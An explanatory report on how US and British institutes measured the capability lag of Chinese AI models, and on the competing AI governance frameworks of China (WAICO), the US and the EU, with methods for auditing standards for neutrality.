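The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. It therefore got about 60% as far as the American models on average, but finished only about a sixth as often as the strongest ones. The average step reached is more relevant to someone worried about partial break-ins, and the completion rate is more relevant to someone worried about complete takeovers.

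NIST disclosed that the simulated network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, because the model's hosting arrangements restricted what the institutes could run. Set-up details can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, a difference larger than CAISI's stated margin of 0.9 points. This difference is small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

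### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best models. Britain's AISI put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months on narrow cyber tasks. An American open model could shorten this kind of lag without any Chinese progress, and a strong closed Chinese model would not affect it. CAISI instead compares the best American and Chinese models, whether open or closed.

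The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models because, as it explains, anyone can remove a model's safeguards once a company releases its weights, and nobody can recall the copies. The time by which open models lag behind closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before criminals can use the same capabilities without safeguards.

AISI also reported a larger gap on a different kind of test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks this fits a pattern in which open models look strong but apply their skills less broadly than proprietary ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models, so he has an interest in that view.

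Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranks models by an index of general ability. It placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, after several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A model's rank can fall in this way even if its performance stays the same. A model that ranks third in general ability can also be far behind at hacking.

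In this table, the lags for GLM-5.2 are the time between its release and that of the American model CAISI found most similar.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro with American models, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, in four fields | About 6 months |
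| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, in hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models with the best models, on narrow cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models with the best models, in general ability | About 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis | All models, in general ability | Kimi K3 third, then ninth |

The fall in CAISI's estimate of China's lag, from eight months in May to six in July, is weak evidence that China was catching up, because the tests also changed. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, a hard test of hacking. It gave no reason in its report. V4 Pro had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping it may have helped Chinese models, while adding ExploitBench probably hurt them. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests in advance for the May report, but readers can't safely compare the two lags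 unless it also keeps the same tests from one report to the next.

Converting scores into months of lag adds uncertainty. Suppose the best American model scored 780 in August and a new one scored 815 in December. A Chinese model released the following April with a score of 800, give or take 28, could plausibly match either, so its lag could be eight months or four. CAISI also draws a trend line through many models, which smooths out such jumps but can't remove the uncertainty in each score.

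These estimates matter because some people want to base policy on them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. On that reasoning, an eight-month lead allows twice as long a slowdown as a four-month lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Better measurement would not settle that question, but officials who quote an estimate of the lead should at least say which models and tasks it covers.

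### The case for CAISI's reports

CAISI has good reason to keep some tests secret, since developers can train a model on published answers. It has also published results that were awkward for American companies, which a purely promotional office could have left out. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor, and that Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.

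Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 assessment also helps, because AISI has less reason than the US Commerce Department to promote American companies, and its staff could have noticed technical mistakes. But Britain is a close American ally, and AISI has a formal agreement with CAISI. The study AISI joined also covered only hacking, so its involvement doesn't validate CAISI's political questions or its eight-month estimate.

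### The case against them

CAISI's secrecy about PortBench prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark, and it also affects developers less evenly than it appears to. CAISI accessed the American models through online services but ran the downloaded DeepSeek and Z.ai models on servers it controlled. American companies' computers therefore processed the PortBench tasks, while the Chinese developers had no chance to see them. There is no evidence that anyone trained on the tasks, but a leak through this route could help only American developers.

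Publication is also uneven. CAISI's agreements with leading developers provide for sharing evaluation results in confidence so that the developers can improve their safeguards. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. CAISI may therefore report a weakness in an American model privately to its developer but describe a weakness in a Chinese model in a public report. One practical defence of this arrangement is that developers would be less willing to give CAISI early access if it published everything it found. Even so, the published reports cannot be taken as a balanced record of which country's models have problems.

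Political framing was a serious problem in September 2025 but much less so afterwards. The capability results deserve more confidence than the political ones because Chinese models also trailed on public tests that others can repeat. The claim about Chinese censorship is also credible, but Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI is not.

### Chinese developers' claims and a Chinese state benchmark

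Chinese developers publish benchmark results to support claims about their models. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a result Z.ai had no way to check.

Chinese authorities have also begun building a state-led benchmark for AI safety. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers. These problems matter to users everywhere, so other countries could have good reason to use the results. If Chinese officials apply the benchmark to American models, they will face the same choices as CAISI about secrecy, safeguards and comparison models. If they add political questions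 based on the Core Socialist Values, American models may do badly, but the result would be as poor a measure of general political neutrality as CAISI's test of Chinese narratives.

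## How governance frameworks serve the states that offer them

A governance framework can influence how other governments regulate AI and whose technology they buy. A national benchmark can make a rival's models look good or bad, but it doesn't include guidance on either decision. China, the United States and the European Union each offer a framework and argue that the countries adopting it will benefit. All three may be right, even if each sponsor also benefits.

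### How a sponsor benefits

As in standards committees, the party that writes the first draft has an advantage because the others spend their time amending its list of topics. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, called for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, gives the organization almost the same task. A phrase that governments have accepted in one group is easier to propose in the next, though the resemblance doesn't show who wrote either text.

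A sponsor can also choose whom to invite. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated its 2024 treaty on AI with eleven states from outside its membership. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state took part. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) openly states its aim of extending cooperation to other states that share its values, but governments left out of the talks can now only accept or decline a text that others wrote.

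A state that hosts a permanent body also benefits, because foreign officials travel there and its citizens can most easily take jobs in the secretariat.

How a framework defines the problem affects who supplies the solution. Beijing, Brussels and Washington each emphasise a real problem that they are best placed to solve. Beijing emphasises unequal access to AI, which implies that countries that export AI should supply more of it. Brussels emphasises abuse of rights, on which experienced regulators have the most to teach. Washington worries mainly about excessive regulation and wants fewer rules, which suits the leading developers.

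A framework can be harder to refuse when it comes with money, training and technology. This support can also create loyalty without any formal condition, because a ministry whose staff trained on one country's systems will find it easier to buy more of them.

### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

China argues that a few rich countries have dominated AI governance and now treat it too much as a security matter. *From solo to symphony* (2026), an article in the state magazine China Today, presents WAICO as the remedy, with countries developing AI together instead of one country leading alone. The complaint about participation is fair. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work.

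President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its principles include respect for national sovereignty over AI and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. These two principles were a basis for WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In 2024 China added a plan to train people and build infrastructure in developing countries, according to India's World. Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference also issued an action plan on global governance.

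On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. None had formally announced its membership before then, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so attendance was a poor guide to support. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, and a later signature brought the total to 38.

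Of the first 37 states, SESEC lists 16 as Asian (counting Russia), 13 as African, five as Latin American or Caribbean, and three as European. The United States, Japan, India and the members of the EU are not among them. A Chinese government centre estimates that the 37 are home to nearly half the world's population. The true share is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

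### Votes, money and the secretariat in WAICO

WAICO's two organs are a Council of all the members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai, which carries them out. According to an article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

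| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members and one for three members, apparently because he rounded down. Fewer votes than the table shows could be enough if some of those present abstained and the Council did not count abstainers as voting.

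These rules give China no veto. With all 38 members voting, China, like any other member, would need 12 allies to block a decision. Some sponsors keep much more formal control. At ITER, an international project to develop fusion energy, the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. Forethought also says the United States gave up some control over Intelsat, an early satellite communications body, in return for the good publicity of running it internationally. China may likewise have given up some control in return for good publicity.

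The first members to ratify may have more influence than the voting rules suggest, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. The Council must then adopt financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. It will probably also have to define the powers of its chair, which the agreement leaves open. Three governments could settle all of this before the other 35 had a vote. Later members could change the rules, but only by consensus or a two-thirds majority.

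Members' annual contributions will follow the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses, and the Council may also consider how rich each member is. WAICO can earn revenue from projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves the money and it does not distort WAICO's purposes. Suppose the members' dues bring in 8 million dollars a year and China donates another 12 million. China would still have one vote in 38, but the other members would think carefully before taking a decision that might cost them 60% of the budget. Published accounts would help outsiders judge this risk.

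The WAICO agreement was probably still one ratification short of taking effect in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first member to approve it that month. Russia's government accepted it soon afterwards, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date Russia's decree accepting it came into force. The date is more likely to be the decree's, unless a third state had also ratified the agreement.

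Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the signatories' first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials asked for a department of AI ethics and condemned the military use of AI. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian matters, so members other than its sponsor are already trying to use the organisation for purposes that the sponsor did not write into the agreement.

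### "International public good" as a diplomatic claim

The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the translation published by Xinhua, states that AI "can also be an international public good for the benefit of mankind". A year later, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented WAICO as a step towards making AI such a good. Model weights that anyone may download are close to being a public good in the economist's sense, but the chips and engineers needed to run them are not.

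The phrase "public good" is more useful as diplomacy than as economics. If AI ought to be a public good, a government that restricts chip exports is withholding something everyone should have. Xi made a related point at the 2026 conference when he opposed stretching the idea of national security to put one country's security above that of others. At the WAICO summit, Iran's representative called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", a common diplomatic term for sanctions. These issues are pressing for Iran, Russia, Belarus and Cuba, which are all under American sanctions, while an Indonesian or Kenyan official may simply want cheaper computing.

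China has also offered to give other developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings, and set up cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing states. The weather system may do more good, because one warning can reach everybody in a storm's path.

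China made these offers to developing countries in general, so a government apparently doesn't have to join WAICO to benefit, which is considerably more neutral than making aid conditional on membership. WAICO's own neutrality is harder to judge, because one of its functions is to match members that need AI with members that supply it. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, while China has over 6,200 AI companies by Xinhua's count. Chinese firms will therefore probably win most of the business even if the matching is fair. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice.

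### The House report on open models

In November 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that China distributes these models as a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence". Their investigation took seven months and included documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

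Some of the committees' evidence is strong. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described how cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" would make users depend on Chinese technology. The committees add that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. They also say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

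This shows that Chinese officials want influence abroad and that some advisers hope for dependence. It is weaker evidence of why each company releases its models, since a developer little known abroad also has commercial reasons to give its product away. The licence terms are not unique to Chinese companies. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

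The committees compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent 5 billion dollars to remove and replace. Models can also be hard to replace, and a company may need months to switch from one that it has built into its products. But Beijing can't switch off a copy that runs on a user's own computers, and the user doesn't need outside engineers to keep it running. Users depend on China mainly for newer versions. If China stopped releasing them, users could keep the models they had but would gradually fall behind.

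The committees also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants. This supports their call for an American one, but it also means users have good reasons to choose Chinese models. A foreign government could accept everything the committees say about Beijing's motives and still decide that a free Chinese model was worth using, provided it tested the model's security and planned for a replacement.

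### What the United States offers

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed exporting the full American AI stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argued that countries would otherwise turn to rivals and that American exports would keep allies from depending on an adversary's technology. It also wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

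An executive order issued on 23 July 2025, the same day as the plan, created the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips and data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. If the department selects a package, the companies can seek federal support, including loans, guarantees and technical assistance.

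A country that buys such a package gets products designed to work together, and perhaps cheaper finance, but it may find it hard to replace one part later. A ministry that wanted only chips could also end up with the cloud service, models and standards bundled with them. The programme doesn't forbid buyers from using other suppliers' products alongside the package, so a lot will depend on the individual contracts.

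In the plan, the White House complained that the UN, the OECD, the G7, the ITU and other international bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He and other officials argue that light regulation lets countries adopt useful technology sooner, and that governments achieve sovereignty by owning and using the best systems available.

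A small country may gain more from a working diagnostic tool than from a law it has no staff to enforce. American models also led in most of the fields that CAISI tested. But light rules are less obviously in a small country's interest when a model causes harm, because the developer saves the cost of precautions while the country where the harm occurs bears much of the damage.

Access to American technology also depends on decisions in Washington. In January 2025 the outgoing administration announced limits on exports of advanced chips to most countries, exempting a small group of close allies. The new administration abandoned the limits in May. In the Action Plan, the White House threatened to use export rules and secondary tariffs against partners that supplied rivals with goods the United States had restricted. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia therefore has reason to worry about dependence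 on either power.

### The Brussels effect

The EU argues that the AI Act protects people and their rights from harm whatever the developer's nationality, and that a company that follows it can sell to about 450 million people under one set of rules. Companies then follow EU rules in other countries too, without any treaty, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". European firms benefit because their foreign competitors have to meet the same compliance costs.

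Whether a company applies an EU rule worldwide depends on how easily it can treat Europe separately. Suppose the EU requires a change to a model that would cost its developer 20 million euros to make worldwide, while a separate European version would cost 50 million. The developer changes the model for everyone. If the EU instead asks only for more documents, which would cost 10 million euros to supply worldwide and 1 million in Europe alone, the developer will probably supply them only in Europe.

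Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. On this view, most AI rules are less likely to spread this way, because companies can keep the same trained model, which is the expensive part, while varying the risk assessments and disclosures by jurisdiction. Advanced general-purpose models may be an exception if regulators require changes to the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues also cite the opposing argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models already apply to the model, so the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it.

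Company behaviour gives some support to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but all three had published their own safety frameworks before it existed, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed what they do elsewhere. Meta refused to sign. Its licence for the Llama 4 models also withheld rights from companies based in the EU, which shows that a developer can keep a product out of Europe instead of changing it worldwide. The EU has weakened the effect further by postponing the high-risk rules, since companies can't extend their compliance to other countries until the duties apply.

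Other governments have copied the EU's vocabulary more readily than its obligations. The AI Act made general-purpose AI a regulatory category. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules on it and found none outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The Brussels effect on AI law therefore looks weak so far, although rules for the most advanced models could still affect how companies behave everywhere.

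### What adopters want and what they take

Schwab and colleagues call their twenty jurisdictions middle powers because they host no frontier AI developer but have influence through their markets, regions or regulation. These governments must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they can't license or tax. Many care more about getting a fair share of the benefits than about preventing risks. They want computing power, skills, models that work in their own languages and a domestic industry.

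The study itself covers only risk. Its findings, as of July 2026, suggest that governments adopt the language of governance much more fully than its legal force:

- Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting).
- Only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law.
- Eleven have something in every area, but only five have more than one provision in each.
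- Four in five of the bodies responsible had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue.

A sponsor that counts the countries using its terms will therefore overestimate its influence. The low figure for binding law may also reflect a sensible choice, because a government with little power over foreign developers can more easily regulate the hospitals, banks and platforms that use their models. Schwab and colleagues found that most binding duties fall on such users. They also discuss the writer Anton Leicht, who thinks these states should focus on how people use AI, because attempts to constrain developers are politically fragile and may backfire.

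Governments rarely have to choose a single sponsor. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Brazil follows the OECD's AI principles and is a founding signatory of WAICO. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes that the United States helped found, and it signed WAICO's agreement on the first day. Joining both has not stopped Kenya from drafting its own rules, which include some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample studied by Schwab and colleagues.

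Suppose training from one sponsor is worth 3 to a country, chips from a second sponsor are worth 4, and each membership takes staff time worth 1. The country gains 2 from the first, 3 from the second and 5 from both. If the chip supplier requires the country to leave the rival group, the country will take the chips and give up the gain of 2 from the training. Exclusive conditions are therefore a better sign that a framework serves its sponsor at the adopters' expense than the sponsor's nationality or speeches. Neither WAICO's agreement, as Magliveras describes it, nor the EU's AI Act contains such a condition. The closest example is the American threat of tariffs on partners who undercut US export controls.

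Singapore tries to remain acceptable to both the United States and China. It worked with NIST to show how AI Verify, its testing framework, corresponds to the American risk framework, and it began a regular dialogue with China on digital policy in 2024. In 2025 it hosted researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. Its national AI programme has built versions of SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

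Singapore's government benefits from its position between the United States and China. Companies from both countries have regional offices there, and firms that test AI can find customers on both sides. The government also has more influence over international rules than a country of six million people would normally have. These interests give it a reason to be fair, because Singapore would lose the trust it depends on if its instruments obviously favoured Washington or Beijing. They also give it a reason to avoid conclusions that would offend either one. A Singaporean framework may therefore offer good guidance on testing methods but poor guidance on questions such as political censorship.

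### Are UN bodies more neutral?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted the terms for two bodies that belong to no single state, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

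The UN's AI panel has good rules. No country can have more than 5% of the seats, and the duty to disclose interests is stricter than any publicly visible rule of Europe's committee on AI standards. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first members, including two Americans and two Chinese, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She objected to the UN governing AI at all, so a different list of experts would probably not have satisfied her.

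States can still influence the process when the panel's members are independent. Natorski argues that governments decide the agenda, negotiate the texts and control what happens afterwards, even when companies and civil society groups take part. The Secretary-General also has considerable power over the panel through his recommendations. António Guterres, who made the first ones, attended WAICO's signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said at the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" must not govern AI, a view that most UN members would share whatever they thought of China.

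The two bodies have little power for anyone to capture. The panel has to summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do, and the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, is a forum for discussion. Magliveras points out that neither can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks this gives WAICO an opening, because the UN would find it difficult to ignore any binding rules or guidelines WAICO adopted. China could then influence the UN more effectively through an organisation with 38 signatories than it could alone.

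The UN bodies are more neutral than the three sponsors' frameworks in who takes part, and probably in their aims, but they offer governments much less because they can't supply chips, loans or access to a large market. A ministry could still use the panel's summaries to check what China, the EU or the US tells it about a risk.

Funding may be the weakest part of the arrangement. The panel and the Dialogue rely largely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, while the UN is cutting staff. A donor that pays for a particular study or meeting can influence which subjects get attention, even if it has no effect on the conclusions. A secure share of the UN's regular budget would reduce this risk, but the United States, which voted against the panel, is the largest contributor to that budget.

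## How to audit a standard or framework for neutrality

A government deciding whether to adopt an instrument from one of these sponsors can examine five things: the procedure that produced it, the people and funding behind it, the history of its text, who pays and who gains, and whether the sponsor would accept the same document from a rival. These checks concern different senses of neutrality.

### Checking the procedure

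Standards bodies owe part of their authority to a reputation for fairness. Charnovitz's *International Standards and the WTO* quotes two commentators who attribute this authority partly to the "righteousness presumably embodied in the principles of governance" of these bodies. An audit of a body's procedures tests whether it deserves that reputation.

The usual criteria are six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted in 2000 (compiled with the committee's other decisions in WTO, 2017). *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls this arguably the most important decision the committee has taken. Each principle suggests a question that an auditor can answer from records.

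| Principle | Question to check |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Can outsiders read the work programme and drafts in time to comment? |
| Openness | Can a relevant body from any WTO member join on the same terms as the others? |
| Impartiality and consensus | Do the records show how the committee dealt with each objection, whoever raised it? |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Can countries with different laws and markets use the text without changing it? |
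| Coherence | Did the body look for similar work elsewhere and explain any overlap? |
| Development dimension | How many developing countries commented or voted, and who paid for them to take part? |

Most of these questions test procedural neutrality. The fourth also concerns a standard's effects, because the committee did not want standards to distort the global market or favour particular countries' requirements.

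In a WTO dispute over tuna, one claim depended on who could join the body that set a standard. Mexico argued that American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels should have followed a standard set under an international agreement on dolphin conservation. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body found that new countries could join that agreement only by invitation, which required the consent of the existing parties. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body was not persuaded. It held that the body behind the standard was not open enough to count as an international standardising body.

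Weiss (2016) concludes from the six principles that whether a standard is international depends on how it was developed, not on which body developed it. This reading suits ASTM, the American standards developer that published his article, because it lets private American bodies compete with ISO and IEC for international status. It is still the right approach for an audit, which should ask the same questions about ISO as about a newcomer.

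An auditor who reads only the rules will overestimate a standard's neutrality. For example, SC 42 gives every participating country a vote, but members from the Global South often abstain. The auditor therefore also needs voting records and lists of who commented, which are much harder to get than the rules.

### Following people and money

Lists of experts, employers, funders and office-holders are evidence about neutrality of aim because they show who had a motive and an opportunity to bias an instrument, but they can't show whether anyone did so.

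*Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, is a useful example of such an audit. The centre examined whether China was capturing ISO and IEC, using more than two decades of data on participation and leadership from annual reports and web pages. China had become the most active participant across the two bodies and had multiplied its leadership positions in their technical committees by between five and 17. Some Western countries, including the United States, had stagnated or declined.

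The centre then compared each country's role with several proxies for its innovation output. China's rise mostly matched its growth in output. European countries, by contrast, had more influence than their innovation would predict, if leadership posts are a fair measure of influence. The centre concluded that capture was not yet apparent but could emerge.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers depend on what the auditor counts and from when. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that China held slightly fewer committee secretariats at the time of their count than in 2016, which is hard to guess from a figure like 17. The centre's data also can't show what people did in their posts. A chair who keeps order and lets others argue may affect the text less than an editor does.

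Seats are a poor measure of influence because a few people do most of the work. A company might hold 20% of a committee's seats but employ three of the five people who write the text. Another company with the same number of seats might use them only to learn early what the standard will require. A better audit would record who wrote each section, who attended regularly and who paid for their time.

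The main questions about funding are how much of the budget comes from one source, how quickly that donor could withdraw it, and whether the donor chooses the projects. A government that gives 5% of a body's income for one study may influence that study more than one that pays 30% of the general budget.

### Tracing whose wording survives

Text tracing comes closer to measuring influence. An auditor collects the first draft, every proposed change and the final text, then records who proposed each change and whether the committee accepted it. This tests whether the committee gave participants an equal hearing when the same rules applied to all of them. It can also provide evidence of aim, for example if a sponsor pressed for wording that only its own products could satisfy.

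An auditor should count substantive proposals separately from corrections of typing errors, and report both the percentage and the number that the committee accepted. Suppose a company proposes 200 changes and the committee accepts 120 (60%), while a consumer group proposes 10 substantive changes and the committee accepts five (50%). If 100 of the company's proposals only corrected typing errors, and the committee accepted 95 of those, then it accepted just 25 of the company's 100 substantive proposals. The consumer group had twice the success rate on substance, but the company changed five times as many provisions. The rate is better evidence of how the committee treated each party, and the number is better evidence of who shaped the text.

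Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) is a study of this kind, though of government rules instead of technical standards. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and then publish the final rule, so outsiders can compare all three. The study covered more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. The researchers looked at whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters.

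The study is good evidence that an open comment procedure can produce one-sided results, but weaker evidence of capture. Businesses may have had better information about what a rule would cost, and an agency should respond to good information. The method could also have understated business influence, because a company that persuaded an agency before the first draft had no need to ask for changes later. Everyday federal rules may differ from international standards, where national bodies filter the comments.

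Nobody can repeat this study for most AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi note that many standards bodies do not disclose who proposed or helped draft a standard. The United States Studies Centre recommends that they publish votes, proposals and levels of contribution where possible. Until they do, an auditor can at least compare finished texts. The European committee went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line when it wrote EN 18286, so anyone with both texts can see which passages it kept or replaced. The comparison shows where European needs differed from the international text, but not who was responsible for the original wording.

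### Measuring who pays and who gains

A standard's neutrality of effect depends on what happens after publication. If meeting a standard costs every firm 200,000 euros a year, that is 2% of revenue for a firm that takes in 10 million euros and 0.002% for one that takes in 10 billion.

The audit covers benefits as well as costs, because a certificate may bring in customers. Suppose it raises every firm's sales by 1%, and each extra euro of sales yields 20 cents of profit before the cost of compliance.

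| Euros a year | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Cost of compliance | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Extra sales | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Profit on extra sales | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Net result | −180,000 | +19.8 million |

A firm breaks even at revenue of 100 million euros, since 1% of that is 1 million and a fifth of that is 200,000. If most of Arden's AI firms are larger than this and most of Belmont's are smaller, the standard favours Arden even though its requirements are the same for everyone.

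The auditor has to compare the cost of complying with a standard to what firms would pay without it. If a small firm spends 200,000 euros to comply, but would otherwise spend 150,000 answering separate questionnaires from 15 customers at 10,000 euros each, the standard adds only 50,000 euros to its costs. Counting the full 200,000 would make the standard look four times as burdensome as it is.

Sales figures can overstate the benefit of a certificate, because successful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose certified firms' sales grow by 12% in a year and other firms' by 8%. If the certified firms were already growing 3 percentage points faster before they got the certificate, it probably accounts for only about 1 point of the 4-point gap. An auditor therefore needs figures from before and after certification, for both certified and uncertified firms.

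An unequal burden isn't necessarily a reason to reject a standard. A requirement to test medical software may burden small firms more than large ones and still be worth having, because a small firm's mistake can harm a patient just as much. The sponsor should then have to show that a cheaper requirement would not protect patients as well.

### Reversing the roles

The last check tests neutrality of justification. The auditor imagines that the same document came from the sponsor's rival. If the sponsor would reject it, the auditor asks why, and whether the rival could reject the original for the same reason.

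The philosopher R. M. Hare used a similar argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A man considers having his debtor sent to prison, but he also owes money to somebody else. If he thinks creditors ought to imprison debtors in such cases, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He can avoid that conclusion only by pointing to a relevant difference between the two cases, and the fact that he is the creditor in one of them is not enough.

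An auditor can test an instrument by swapping the parties' names in each clause. A requirement that developers report serious accidents is equally acceptable whoever wrote it. But a country that hosts an organisation may be much less willing to let the host appoint its head if the organisation is moved to a rival's capital.

Sponsors can easily claim that they would accept a document nobody has offered them, so their reactions to real proposals are better evidence. Two large exporters might accept each other's standards even if those standards excluded every small producer, so the role reversal should include parties who had no part in the bargain. Some refusals are fair. A government may distrust a rival's security standard because that rival has used certified equipment for spying, which is a relevant difference if true.

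### ISO/IEC 42001 and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The six principles apply fairly well to WAICO's agreement, even though it is a treaty rather than a standard, because the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards. The RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, describes these functions in its notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

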